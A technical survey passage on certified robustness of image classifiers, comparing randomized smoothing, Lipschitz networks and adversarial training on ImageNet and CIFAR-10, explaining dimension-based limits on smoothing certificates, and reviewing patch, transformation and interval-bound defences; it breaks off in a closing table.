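### Why 71% certified and 71% attacked are not equal

DDS certifies 71.1% of ImageNet images and AdvXL classifies 71.0% correctly under attack, but these figures don't show that the between-model gap has closed, because they cover perturbations of different sizes. The DDS figure is for L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. The AdvXL figure is for L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, which can have an L2 length of up to 6.1, and DDS has no certificates at that distance.

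Comparing certified and attacked accuracy can mislead when the threat models differ, even within one network. Lai and colleagues tested a BRONet on CIFAR-10 that had 70.6% certified accuracy at L2 36/255 but only 21.0% accuracy under an attack at L∞ 8/255. Under a single threat model, attacked accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy.

Converting the L2 certificate into an L∞ certificate loses much of the guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 108/255 covers an L∞ radius of just under 2/255. The network certifies 42.5% of images at this L2 radius and correctly classifies 68.8% under attack at L∞ 2/255, a gap of at least 26 points. In the same comparison, two networks designed for L∞ certificates have gaps of only about 3 points at L∞ 2/255.

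### Comparing the best models under the same norm

Wang and colleagues tested their models and several earlier ones at L2 radius 2, which papers on smoothing also use. At this radius, DDS certifies 29.5% of ImageNet images, and DensePure, the variant that votes over many restorations, certifies 42.2%. The ViT-g keeps 70.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gap between the ViT-g's attacked accuracy and the certified accuracy is 28 points for DensePure and 41 for DDS. It would probably be wider if someone trained such a large network against L2 attacks, since AdvXL trained only against L∞ ones.

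The size of the input images complicates this comparison. At a fixed L2 radius, an attacker has to spread a change of the same L2 length over more pixel values when the image is larger. At radius 2, an attacker who changes all values equally can shift each one by 1.3 grey levels at 224 × 224 pixels and 0.9 at 336 × 336. An earlier ConvNeXt-L network kept 47.0% accuracy at L2 radius 2 on 224 × 224 images and 56.2% on 320 × 320 images. Under L∞ 4/255, which limits the change to each value separately, the larger images added less than 2 points.

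Wang and colleagues probably tested their largest models at 336 × 336, the image size used at the end of training. Subtracting the 9 points that the ConvNeXt-L gained from larger images still leaves a gap of about 19 points to DensePure. The gap was 7 points in 2023, when the best attacked accuracy at 224 × 224 was 49.4%, so the between-model gap at radius 2 has widened.

A stronger attack might narrow this gap, but it would have to lower the ViT-g's accuracy by 28 points to bring it down to DensePure's certified accuracy. Switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the Swin-B transformer's accuracy by 2.3 points.

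Certified accuracy is much closer to attacked accuracy at smaller radii. Every perturbation within radius 0.5 is also within radius 2, so the ViT-g's accuracy under attack at 0.5 should lie between 70.4%, its accuracy under attack at radius 2, and 83.9%, its clean accuracy. DensePure certifies 77.8% at 0.5, so the gap between the two models is at most about 6 points, and there may be none. With the published DDS result of 71.1%, the gap is at most about 13 points. Smoothing has therefore come close to adversarial training on ImageNet at this radius, though it requires much more computation per image.

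CIFAR-10 allows a comparison at an L2 radius of 0.5 without the problem of image size. After fine-tuning, DDS certifies 65.5% of the images, while adversarially trained networks on the *RobustBench* leaderboard have classified more than 80% correctly under attack since 2021, a gap of at least 14 points. Diffusion models hardly changed this gap, although DDS brought a large improvement at the same radius on ImageNet. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, SmoothAdv had already certified 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images in 2019 with extra training data, only 2 points less than DDS.

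### Diffusion purification without a proof

Attacked accuracy can also fall. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses a diffusion model in much the same way as DDS but offers no certificate. It adds noise to the picture, denoises it step by step, and classifies the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation so that the diffusion model removes both. DiffPure doesn't need thousands of votes, so a prediction takes far less computation than a DDS certificate.

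Nie and colleagues measured DiffPure's robustness with existing attacks and reported strong results. But DiffPure's random noise changes the gradient from one run to the next, and calculating that gradient through its long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of computation. Either problem can make an attack fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, as unusable gradients did with earlier defences.

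In 2023, Lee and Kim re-evaluated diffusion purification with PGD attacks that averaged the gradient over repeated random runs. They found accuracy well below that reported in the original evaluation. Any comparison that had used DiffPure's first results as the best accuracy under attack would therefore have overstated the gap to certified methods. Correcting those results would have narrowed the gap without any improvement in certification.

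### Are Lipschitz networks closing the gap?

Brau and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 tutorial that Lipschitz-bounded layers have been narrowing the gap between empirical robustness and formal guarantees over the past decade. They don't say which gap they mean or give a series of measurements for it. The table gives figures relevant to this claim. The second column is the within-model gap of Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, and the third is its largest possible value on ImageNet. The last three columns show the highest ImageNet accuracies from the works covered here, listed only for years when they rose. Empty cells mean these works contain no new record or no comparable measurement.

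| Year | CIFAR-10 gap, L2 36/255 | ImageNet limit, L2 36/255 | Certified, L2 2.0 | Attacked, L2 2.0 | Attacked, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.8 | | 30.4% | | |
| 2022 | 6.9 | | 42.2% | | 47.6% |
| 2023 | up to 4.5 | 10.6 | | 56.2% | 59.6% |
| 2024 | 4.2 | 10.7 | | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| 2025 | 6.2 | 11.7 | | | |
| 2026 | | 15.8 | | | |

The CIFAR-10 results support the claim that the gap within a single model at a small radius narrowed up to 2024, but they give no sign of further narrowing since. The gap also narrowed over the full decade in a simpler sense, since ordinary networks had no useful certificates and Lipschitz networks now certify 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255.

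It is unclear whether the between-model gap on ImageNet has narrowed. An adversarially trained network's accuracy at 36/255 should lie between its accuracy at radius 2 and its clean accuracy. For the ConvNeXt-L tested at 320 × 320, the best of the 2023 models at radius 2, that range is 56.2% to 78.2%, or 21 to 43 points above LiResNet. For AdvXL's ViT-g, it is 70.4% to 83.9%, or 29 to 43 points above LipNeXt. Because these ranges overlap, the gap may have narrowed or widened, but it is still at least 29 points.

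LipNeXt was trained on the 1.28 million images in the standard training set, and AdvXL on a thousand times as many. If certified accuracy is low partly because networks have limited capacity, as Hu and colleagues suggest, larger networks trained on more images might raise it. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

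Adversarial training may be closer to its limit on CIFAR-10. The 74% record there took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to a trend fitted in the same work, accuracy will level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off after training on more than 5 billion samples, so the record for attacked accuracy may continue to rise while researchers work to improve certified methods.

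## Why certified radii stay small

Some limits on certified radii follow from theorems, and others come only from current methods. Attack benchmarks on ImageNet use an L∞ radius of 4/255. To certify that radius through an L2 proof, smoothing would have to cover an L2 radius of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. Smoothing certifies at most 3.2σ with 10,000 unanimous votes, so σ would have to be at least 1.9, nearly twice the full range from black to white. DDS already labels only 60% of unperturbed images correctly at σ = 1.0. Using 100,000 votes would lower the required σ only to 1.6, and a million would lower it only to 1.4.

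### What the noise destroys

Suppose two photographs are identical except for one pale whisker, which is ten pixels long, one pixel wide and 0.3 brighter than the background. The whisker changes 30 values, so the L2 distance D between the photographs is 0.3 × √30, or 1.64. Someone who receives a noisy copy and has to decide which photograph it came from will, with the best possible test, be right with probability

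Φ(D / 2σ).

Only the noise along the line between the two photographs matters, and the test fails when that noise moves the noisy copy past the midpoint. No denoiser or classifier can do better than this test, however much data it was trained on.

| Noise level | Vote share needed for L2 radius 6.1 | Best possible test for the whisker |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | out of reach | 99.9% |
| σ = 0.5 | out of reach | 95% |
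| σ = 1.0 | out of reach | 79% |
| σ = 1.9 | 99.93% | 67% |
| σ = 3 | 97.9% | 61% |
| σ = 6 | 84.5% | 55% |

"Out of reach" means that sampling cannot establish the required share. Even at σ = 1.0 it would take about 12 billion unanimous votes.

At σ = 1.9, a diffusion model may still draw a whisker if the rest of the picture suggests a cat, but the whisker then comes from its training images. When two similar categories differ only in such details, the model's output is a guess, and wrong guesses take votes from the correct class when the certificate needs near-unanimity. Smoothing works because noise makes an attacker's small change hard to detect, but the noise also hides real differences of the same size.

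### Would another kind of noise do better?

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Four papers from 2020 tested this idea for the Lp norms,

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

which approach the L∞ norm as p grows. For p of 2 or more, Gaussian smoothing certifies an Lp radius equal to its L2 radius divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p). For L∞, this means dividing by √d, which is 388 on ImageNet.

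The simplest proof that other noise does no better, up to a constant factor, is by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that every pixel value receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Consider a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise moves this total by about σ√d, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by εd. The attack outweighs the noise once ε is around σ/√d, whatever the shape of the noise distribution. If p is the winner's vote share and q the runner-up's, the exact statement for L∞ is

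radius ≤ σ / (2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q).

Some noise distributions give much smaller certified radii than Gaussian noise. For noise drawn uniformly between two limits, Kumar and colleagues show that the L∞ radius is below 2√3 σ/d. Certifying a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet would then require a σ of about 680.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent noise. They consider any single noise distribution that protects every base classifier against Lp perturbations of size ε, for p above 2, whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than a gap δ in vote share. For at least 99% of the pixel values, they prove that the variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to

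ε² d^(1 − 2/p) (1 − δ)/δ².

For L∞ this means that the standard deviation grows as √d. The proof has three steps:

1. If some test could distinguish the noise from a shifted copy of it reliably enough, a base classifier could use that test and change its answer under the shift. The two distributions must therefore overlap heavily for every permitted shift.
2. A shift of ε in every value has an L2 length of ε√d. To hide it, the noise along that direction must be of comparable size.
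3. At least d/2 such directions are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared noise along them adds up, so the noise must be large in total. A further argument removes the noisiest pixel values one by one and shows that nearly all the others must be noisy too.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove the most general of these results. They allow the noise distribution to differ arbitrarily from one image to the next, and call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions. First, any base classifier that gives a label at least 1/2 + s of the votes at one image must still give it at least half at every image within distance ε. Second, for any two images at least 1 apart, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least ℓ. The second condition rules out noise so strong that all images look alike. If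 s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, then

ε ≤ constant × min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

The right-hand side shrinks as 1/√d for L∞ and stays constant for L1 and L2, so the guaranteed radius cannot grow with the number of pixels under any of these norms.

The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to noise distributions. Under the two conditions, nearby images must map to distributions that are hard to tell apart, and distant images to distributions that some test can distinguish, so the map must roughly preserve distances. The proof uses cotype, a quantity from geometry, to show that this is impossible for L∞. After d steps of length 1, one along each pixel value and with random signs, the total displacement in the L∞ norm is still 1, but in the space of probability distributions, random steps accumulate to a length of order √d. Any map from one space to the other must therefore distort some distances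 by a factor of that order.

The fourth paper, *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020), analyses a way of calculating certificates that matches the shape of the noise to the Lp norm. The method measures how far a perturbation moves the noise distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The resulting radius shrinks to zero as p grows unless σ grows without limit. Using a large finite p to approximate L∞ doesn't help much on ImageNet, because p would have to be about 1.35 million for the Lp unit ball to have 99% of the volume of the L∞ one.

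| Paper | Noise covered | Norms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | independent and identical for each value | p > 2 | radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) |
| Blum and colleagues | any single distribution | p > 2 | noise variance grows as d^(1 − 2/p) |
| Yang and colleagues | any, even if it varies between images | all p from 1 to ∞ | radius at most of order min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)) |
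| Hayes | generalized Gaussian, one type of certificate | large p | this certificate's radius vanishes |

Choosing σ separately for each image creates a further problem in high dimensions. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains that two Gaussian distributions with different σ become easier to tell apart as the dimension d grows, even when they are centred on the same image. On ImageNet, noise has a length of about 388 at σ = 1.0 and about 310 at σ = 0.8, and each length varies by less than 1 from sample to sample, so a base classifier could tell the two apart by length alone. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying that σ doesn't change within the radius.

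### How much the theorems rule out

All four results concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the observed vote shares. They do not limit how robust a particular smoothed network is, and they do not apply to Lipschitz networks. They describe how radii change as d grows, but their constants make the bounds loose at ImageNet image sizes.

For L∞ 4/255 and a vote gap of 0.5, the explicit bound of Blum and colleagues requires noise with a standard deviation (σ) of at least 0.30, while Gaussian smoothing needs 9.0. At the vote share that 10,000 unanimous votes establish, the general bound of Kumar and colleagues requires a σ of at least 0.23, and their sharper bound for a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise requires 0.56, while Gaussian smoothing needs 1.9. The theorems therefore don't rule out certifying the worked example, but nobody in these papers found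 a distribution that needs nearly as little noise as the bounds allow. In tests on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found nothing better than Gaussian noise for L2, and for L∞ the best distributions were also spherically symmetric.

The second condition in their definition is fairly demanding for photographs. Under the L∞ norm, two pictures are at distance 1 if they differ only in one pixel value, which is 0 in one picture and 1 in the other. A useful smoothing scheme must keep such pictures distinguishable, although a classifier for photographs hardly ever needs to tell them apart.

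The task is easier to picture at lower resolution. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels shrinks a 224 × 224 picture to 56 × 56. If no original value changes by more than 4/255, no average does either. The small picture has 9,408 values, so the L2 radius to cover falls from 6.1 to 1.5 and the required σ from 1.9 to 0.48. The lower σ is not an advantage in itself, because averaging a noisy full-size picture also reduces its noise from σ = 1.9 to 0.48. The classifier has to recognise almost all noisy copies of a 56 × 56 picture at σ = 0.48.

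If that resolution is enough to recognise a category, photographing the same scene with a sharper camera increases d without reducing the L∞ radius. The noise per original pixel grows as √d, as Blum and colleagues require, but the coarse picture survives because its information is spread over many pixels. Their claim that the noise will eventually dominate the useful information therefore doesn't follow for such information. The certified radius must vanish only if fine details matter at every resolution. ImageNet lies between these two cases, because its many similar animal breeds often differ in small details.

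Some methods exploit the low effective dimension of photographs directly. Pfrommer and colleagues proposed projected randomized smoothing in 2023, which raises a lower bound on the volume of the certified region. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in a lower-dimensional space and derives an L2 radius for the original image. A larger volume does not imply a larger radius. If a projection discards fine detail, perturbations made only of fine detail have no effect, so the certified region can extend very far in those directions. But an attacker can choose another direction. For example, block averaging does not weaken an L∞ perturbation that brightens the whole image evenly.

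### Certificates that use more than the vote share

The 2020 results assume that the certifier uses only how often the base classifier predicts each label. Yang and colleagues suggest using more information about the classifier to get around their theorem, and mention an earlier algorithm that does this but was 100 times slower than the usual one. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also proposes gathering information about the classifier separately from the smoothing.

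Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, put the idea into practice with a second vote. The worst-case base classifier in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues has a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, or about 3σ for a nearly unanimous vote. Typical noise on ImageNet has a length of 388σ. Such a classifier would therefore also mislabel some copies with much weaker noise, which a second sample can check:

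1. Estimate the winning label's vote share under the usual noise.
2. Estimate its share under a second distribution, such as the same noise restricted to vectors below a certain length.
3. Among all base classifiers that fit both shares, find the lowest share that the label could have after a perturbation of length r.
4. Certify the largest r for which this lowest share stays above one half.

The third step has no simple formula, but a numerical search over two unknowns solves it, with allowances for numerical error.

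In theory the gain is large. Li and colleagues assume that the base classifier makes no errors on noise shorter than a certain length, chosen so that a fixed share of Gaussian noise is shorter. For sufficiently large d, they then prove an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. If ImageNet images are large enough for the theorem to apply, that is 7.8σ, so a σ of 0.78 would cover the radius of 6.1. The result depends on a special noise distribution whose length varies far more than that of Gaussian noise. They also show that, under the same assumption, no certification method can guarantee a radius proportional to √d with Gaussian noise.

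In practice the certifier has to estimate both shares by sampling, and the resulting uncertainty quickly suppresses the growth with √d. The next table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images for two ways of training the base classifier. Every case uses the same special noise and 100,000 votes per image, which the double method splits between its two samples.

| Training | Certificate | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 2.0 | L2 3.0 |
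|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on noisy images | usual | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| on noisy images | double sampling | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| for consistent votes | usual | 49.8% | 36.8% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| for consistent votes | double sampling | 52.4% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 10.4% |

The gains are 1.4 to 5 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the usual certificate still does as well or slightly better. They expect larger gains from training methods designed for double sampling, because existing methods all favour the usual certificate.

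Hayes attacked smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers and found adversarial examples at 2 to 2.5 times the certified L2 radius. For those images, even a perfect certificate could increase the radius by at most that factor. Part of the gap came from the certificate Hayes used, which is weaker than that of Cohen and colleagues. Going from an L2 radius of 0.5, where smoothing does well, to 6.1 is a 12-fold increase, most of which would have to come from more robust classifiers.

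### Can a 1-Lipschitz classifier be accurate?

Lipschitz networks add no noise, so the dimension results do not apply to them. Their certified radii are limited by the distance between images with different labels, because the certified balls around two such images cannot overlap. Certifying every image at radius ε therefore requires the classes to be at least 2ε apart.

This separation is also sufficient, at least for a fixed set of images. Take two classes A and B, let d_A(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image in A, and define d_B(x) in the same way. The score

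F(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x)) / 2

is 1-Lipschitz, because each distance changes by at most as much as x moves. At an image in A, d_A is zero and d_B is at least 2ε, so the score is at least ε. The label then stays the same for every perturbation shorter than ε. The argument for B is the same with the sign reversed.

The radii used in current benchmarks require little separation between images with different labels. At the usual Lipschitz radius of 36/255, two such images must be 0.28 apart, which is a root-mean-square difference of 0.2 grey levels between their values. Radius 1 requires a difference of 1.3 levels and radius 6.1 a difference of 8. Photographs of different scenes usually differ by far more. At a difference of 50 levels, two photographs are 76 apart, which leaves room for a radius of 38 around each. The exceptions are near-duplicates with different labels, which ImageNet's labelling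 errors can produce. No classifier can label both images of such a pair correctly and certify a useful radius around each.

The function F is only a nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new picture by the closest stored one, and it would perform badly on new photographs. A stronger argument applies to any accurate classifier that has a Lipschitz constant. Dividing all its scores by that constant makes them 1-Lipschitz without changing the labels. Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can in principle be as accurate as unconstrained ones. The bound by itself does not reduce clean accuracy, although the certificates may be tiny.

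Brau and colleagues point out that the largest possible certificate at an image is its distance to the decision boundary, and that this distance is a function with slope 1 almost everywhere. For two classes, the ideal score is therefore the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score gives the same labels as the original classifier and certifies all of its true robustness. With more classes, each class's score can be the distance to the edge of its region for images inside the region, and zero for images outside it.

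### Function class, training or data?

The low certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks is very unlikely to be a limit of 1-Lipschitz functions themselves. AdvXL's ViT-g, the adversarially trained network from the previous section, keeps 70.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at L2 radius 2. If its true robust accuracy is close to that, then by the argument above, a 1-Lipschitz function exists that certifies about 70% of ImageNet images at radius 2. Even if the attack missed so much that the true figure is only 45%, the function would still certify more images at radius 2 than the 41.2% that LipNeXt certifies at a radius 14 times smaller.

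A function may exist even if no network of practical size can compute it. Deciding whether a classifier is robust at a given radius is NP-complete, which keeps exact verification from scaling to ImageNet. Knowing the exact distance to the decision boundary would settle the question for any radius. A Lipschitz network has to approximate this distance in one pass, using layers that each obey a bound, which rules out ordinary attention. Larger LipNeXt models certify more images, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity.

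A lack of training data explains part of the shortfall, as BRONet's gain from generated images suggests. But Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-H on only the standard ImageNet training set, and it classified 76.5% of clean images correctly, while LipNeXt reached 57.0% with the same training set. A lack of data therefore cannot by itself explain the difference of almost 20 points. The restrictions on the layers, and the difficulty of training under them, probably account for most of it. No one has yet trained a Lipschitz network on a billion images, so how much it would gain is unknown.

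LipNeXt loses clean accuracy when it is trained for radius 1, probably also because its capacity is limited. The ViT-g is both more accurate and more robust under attack, so this loss is not inherent in the data.

### When stability becomes an error

A sufficiently large perturbation changes what the picture shows. Under L∞, an attacker who may change every pixel value by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey picture only one label, so only images with that label can have valid certificates at this radius. On a test set with equally many images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, certified accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.1%. This radius is about 32 times the benchmark's 4/255.

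Labels can change at a much smaller distance under the L2 norm, because an attacker may concentrate the change in one place. Changing n pixels by about 0.3 in each of the three colour channels produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.3 × √(3n).

| L2 radius | Area the attacker can repaint |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 pixel |
| 3 | about 6 × 6 pixels |
| 6.1 | about 12 × 12 pixels |
| 20 | about 38 × 38 pixels |

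At radius 20, an attacker could paint a different small animal into a landscape. A classifier certified at that radius must keep the old label, so it is guaranteed to be wrong on the altered picture. This still counts as a success in certified accuracy, which is scored only against the true label of the original picture. On handwritten digits the problem appears at smaller radii. Adding a bar of twelve white pixels, an L2 distance of about 3.5, can turn a 1 into a 7. Tramèr and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, in a separate paper from their study of broken defences.

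At the radii in current use on ImageNet, from 0.14 to 3, such changes can rarely alter the correct label, so the task itself does not explain why certified accuracy is low there. At a radius of 6.1, they can begin to alter it for categories that differ in a small patch, such as the marking on a bird's head. An L∞ attacker limited to 4 grey levels could not repaint that marking. Using an L2 certificate to prove L∞ robustness therefore demands more than the original threat model, because the classifier's prediction must stay the same when a patch of 12 × 12 pixels is repainted, as well as when the whole picture changes faintly.

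## Other kinds of perturbation, and what a certificate is worth in practice

### Why norm balls became the standard

A proof needs an exact description of the changes it covers, and few of the changes that matter in practice have one. For example, no formula picks out every picture that a person would still call a husky. A norm ball, however, is defined by one short formula that applies to every picture. Researchers chose small balls because people usually cannot see the changes inside them.

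Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that no general definition of similar meaning can be precise enough for certification. A second network could test whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker might fool both that network and the classifier at once, which would make a certificate that relied on the second network unsound.

Norm balls don't cover many of the ways an attacker can alter a picture, such as adding a sticker, turning the camera or changing the light. Researchers have certified robustness to some of these changes by describing each one exactly.

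### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small region of the picture that the attacker may fill with anything, such as a printed sticker. A square of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 × 224 picture. Repainting it can change the picture by an L2 distance of up to 55, about 18 times the largest radius in the smoothing results above. But the attacker cannot change the rest of the picture, and the square has only 37,249 possible positions.

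Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use this restriction to protect any image classifier without changing its architecture. Their method hides parts of the picture behind masks:

1. Apply 36 masks, one at a time, and classify each masked picture. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that led to a minority label and add every mask in the set to it in turn. If all 36 doubly masked pictures keep the minority label, return it.
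3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

For a 2% patch, their formulas give masks of 64 × 64 pixels at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. The program certifies a clean picture if the classifier gives the correct label under all 666 pairs of masks, including those in which both masks are the same.

Suppose a picture of a husky passes this check and an attacker then adds a patch. The three steps cannot return a wrong label:

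- The masked pictures cannot all agree on "wolf", because one mask hides the patch and leads to "husky".
- If "wolf" is a minority label, it fails the second step, because one of the added masks hides the patch and brings back "husky".
- If "wolf" is the majority label, "husky" is a minority label. The mask that hides the patch leaves a clean picture, which keeps the label "husky" under every added mask, so the second step returns "husky".

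The proof uses no sampling and no bound on the network's slope. With a vision transformer, the defence labels 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network undefended. The best earlier certified defence reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. The next table shows PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against different patches.

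| What the attacker may repaint | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square of 64 × 64 pixels, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square of 112 × 112 pixels, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any one rectangle of at most 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two rows, which come from 500 test pictures, show how much the result depends on knowing the shape and number of patches in advance. Covering two square patches takes a pair of masks, so the classifier must classify the picture correctly under every set of four masks. If a patch is larger than the defender assumed, the guarantee no longer applies.

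A prediction takes about 0.67 seconds per picture with 36 masks. Fewer, larger masks reduce the time to 0.08 seconds but also lower certified accuracy to 44.3%.

The classifier must also work on masked pictures. Two masks can hide about a sixth of the picture, which may be too much for an ordinary classifier. On German traffic signs, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of pictures with two normally trained networks. Mask-aware training raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Before this training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy even under actual patch attacks, because the networks misclassified the masked pictures. The tests used 2,000 pictures and digital patches, so they do not show how well the defence works against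 printed stickers.

Some masking methods guarantee only that they will detect a patch, which is easier than guaranteeing the correct label. Minority Reports, an earlier detection method, reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the picture, in tests by Xiang and colleagues. An attacker can make such a system raise an alarm on every picture, and an alarm doesn't help a vehicle that has no human driver. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares the share of pictures certified with the share defended against actual patch attacks for three detection methods. The two shares were much closer on ImageNet than on traffic signs, so certification appears to underestimate robustness less on ImageNet, the harder dataset.

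*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, with a single round of masking and full recovery of the label. The masks overlap so that at least six of them completely cover any given patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree, the method returns a label that has exactly six votes, or the majority label if no label has exactly six.

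This voting rule does not seem to support the claim. Suppose six masks hide the patch and lead to "husky", a few others hide enough of it to do the same, and hundreds leave it visible and lead to "wolf". "Husky" then has more than six votes, so the rule returns "wolf". The theorems on mask coverage do not exclude this case. The claimed figure is close to what Minority Reports achieved for detection alone, and it is safer to treat it as evidence about detection. The promised saving in computation is also doubtful, because for the mask size in the experiment, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masked pictures, more than the 666 that a PatchCleanser certificate needs.

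### Brightness, rotation and other transformations

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to a transformation if the noise is added to the transformation's parameters instead of the pixel values. In the simplest case, brightness, the smoothed classifier labels many copies of a picture, each brightened or darkened by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label. Brightening by b and then by b′ is the same as brightening once by b + b′, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies in one dimension, and the label stays the same for every brightness shift smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

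With σ = 0.2 and a vote share of 99%, the certified shift is 0.47, almost half the range from black to white. On a 224 × 224 picture, that shift has an L2 length of about 180. The certified shift can be this large because the certificate covers only a single direction, so it gives no protection if the attacker changes even one pixel differently from the rest. The certificate also assumes that no value is cut off at black or white, because two shifts with cut-off values no longer combine into a single shift.

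Rotation is harder for a similar reason. A program that rotates a picture has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones, and the corners leave the frame. Rotating by 10° and then by 5° therefore gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 15°. One solution is to certify a fine grid of angles, each with an L2 radius large enough to cover every rotation between that angle and the next. Together, these small L2 certificates guarantee a whole range of angles.

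*TSS* (2020) gives a common framework for smoothing certificates against such transformations, and lists tighter and more efficient certificates as future work. *DeformRS* (2021) extends smoothing from single transformations, such as rotation and translation, to vector fields, which assign a separate shift to every pixel position. A free vector field on a 224 × 224 image has 100,352 parameters, compared with one for a rotation, so it can describe many more distortions. Its certificate, however, again covers only shifts of limited size.

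### Perceptual distance

A perceptual metric is a network that estimates how similar two images look to a person. *LipSim* (2023) shows that DreamSim, a leading perceptual metric, is vulnerable to adversarial examples, and builds a certified alternative. A 1-Lipschitz network maps each image to a feature vector, which the method projects onto the unit ball by scaling any vector with norm above 1 down to norm 1. The distance between two images is one minus the inner product of their projected vectors.

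Neither the network nor the projection can increase the length of a perturbation, so a perturbation of length r changes this distance by at most r. If a reference picture is at distance 0.30 from picture A and 0.45 from picture B, perturbing the reference by less than 0.075 cannot make B closer than A, because each distance changes by less than half the 0.15 difference.

This partly answers the objection that an attacker could fool the metric. But the certificate covers only small L2 changes to an image. It does not show that the metric agrees with human judgement, or certify a classifier on every image the metric scores as similar.

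### One grey level on reduced-size ImageNet

For L∞ certificates, most researchers use bound propagation, one of the incomplete methods introduced earlier. The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation (IBP), encloses the possible values at each layer in a box. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, a linear layer with weights W moves the centre of the box from c to Wc and changes the distances from the centre to the sides from r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

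Boxes don't capture how values depend on each other. For example, suppose two inputs a and b can each vary by ε. If one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds the two results, the output is 2a. It can vary by only 2ε, but the boxes allow 4ε. This excess grows from layer to layer.

Training can keep the boxes small, but clean accuracy then suffers. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes the compromise behind current methods. For each rival, the loss mixes the correct class's lead under an attack with the lower bound on its lead from IBP:

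(1 − α) × lead under attack + α × lower bound.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP training. After training, a slower, more exact verifier checks which predictions it can certify.

De Palma adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The new network learns to keep its features close to the teacher's, even on perturbed images. This improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, but De Palma still calls the clean accuracy of such networks far from ideal.

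The largest test in this line of work uses ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at L∞ 1/255. Each pixel value may change by at most one grey level, so the whole perturbation has an L2 length of at most 0.43. In the patch comparison by Xiang and colleagues, a defence based on IBP was computationally infeasible on full-size ImageNet pictures.

### What the certifiable sets have in common

Each of these proofs depends on a tight limit on the attacker.

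| Changes covered | What the attacker controls | What makes a proof possible |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | everything inside a small region | a few masks cover every position |
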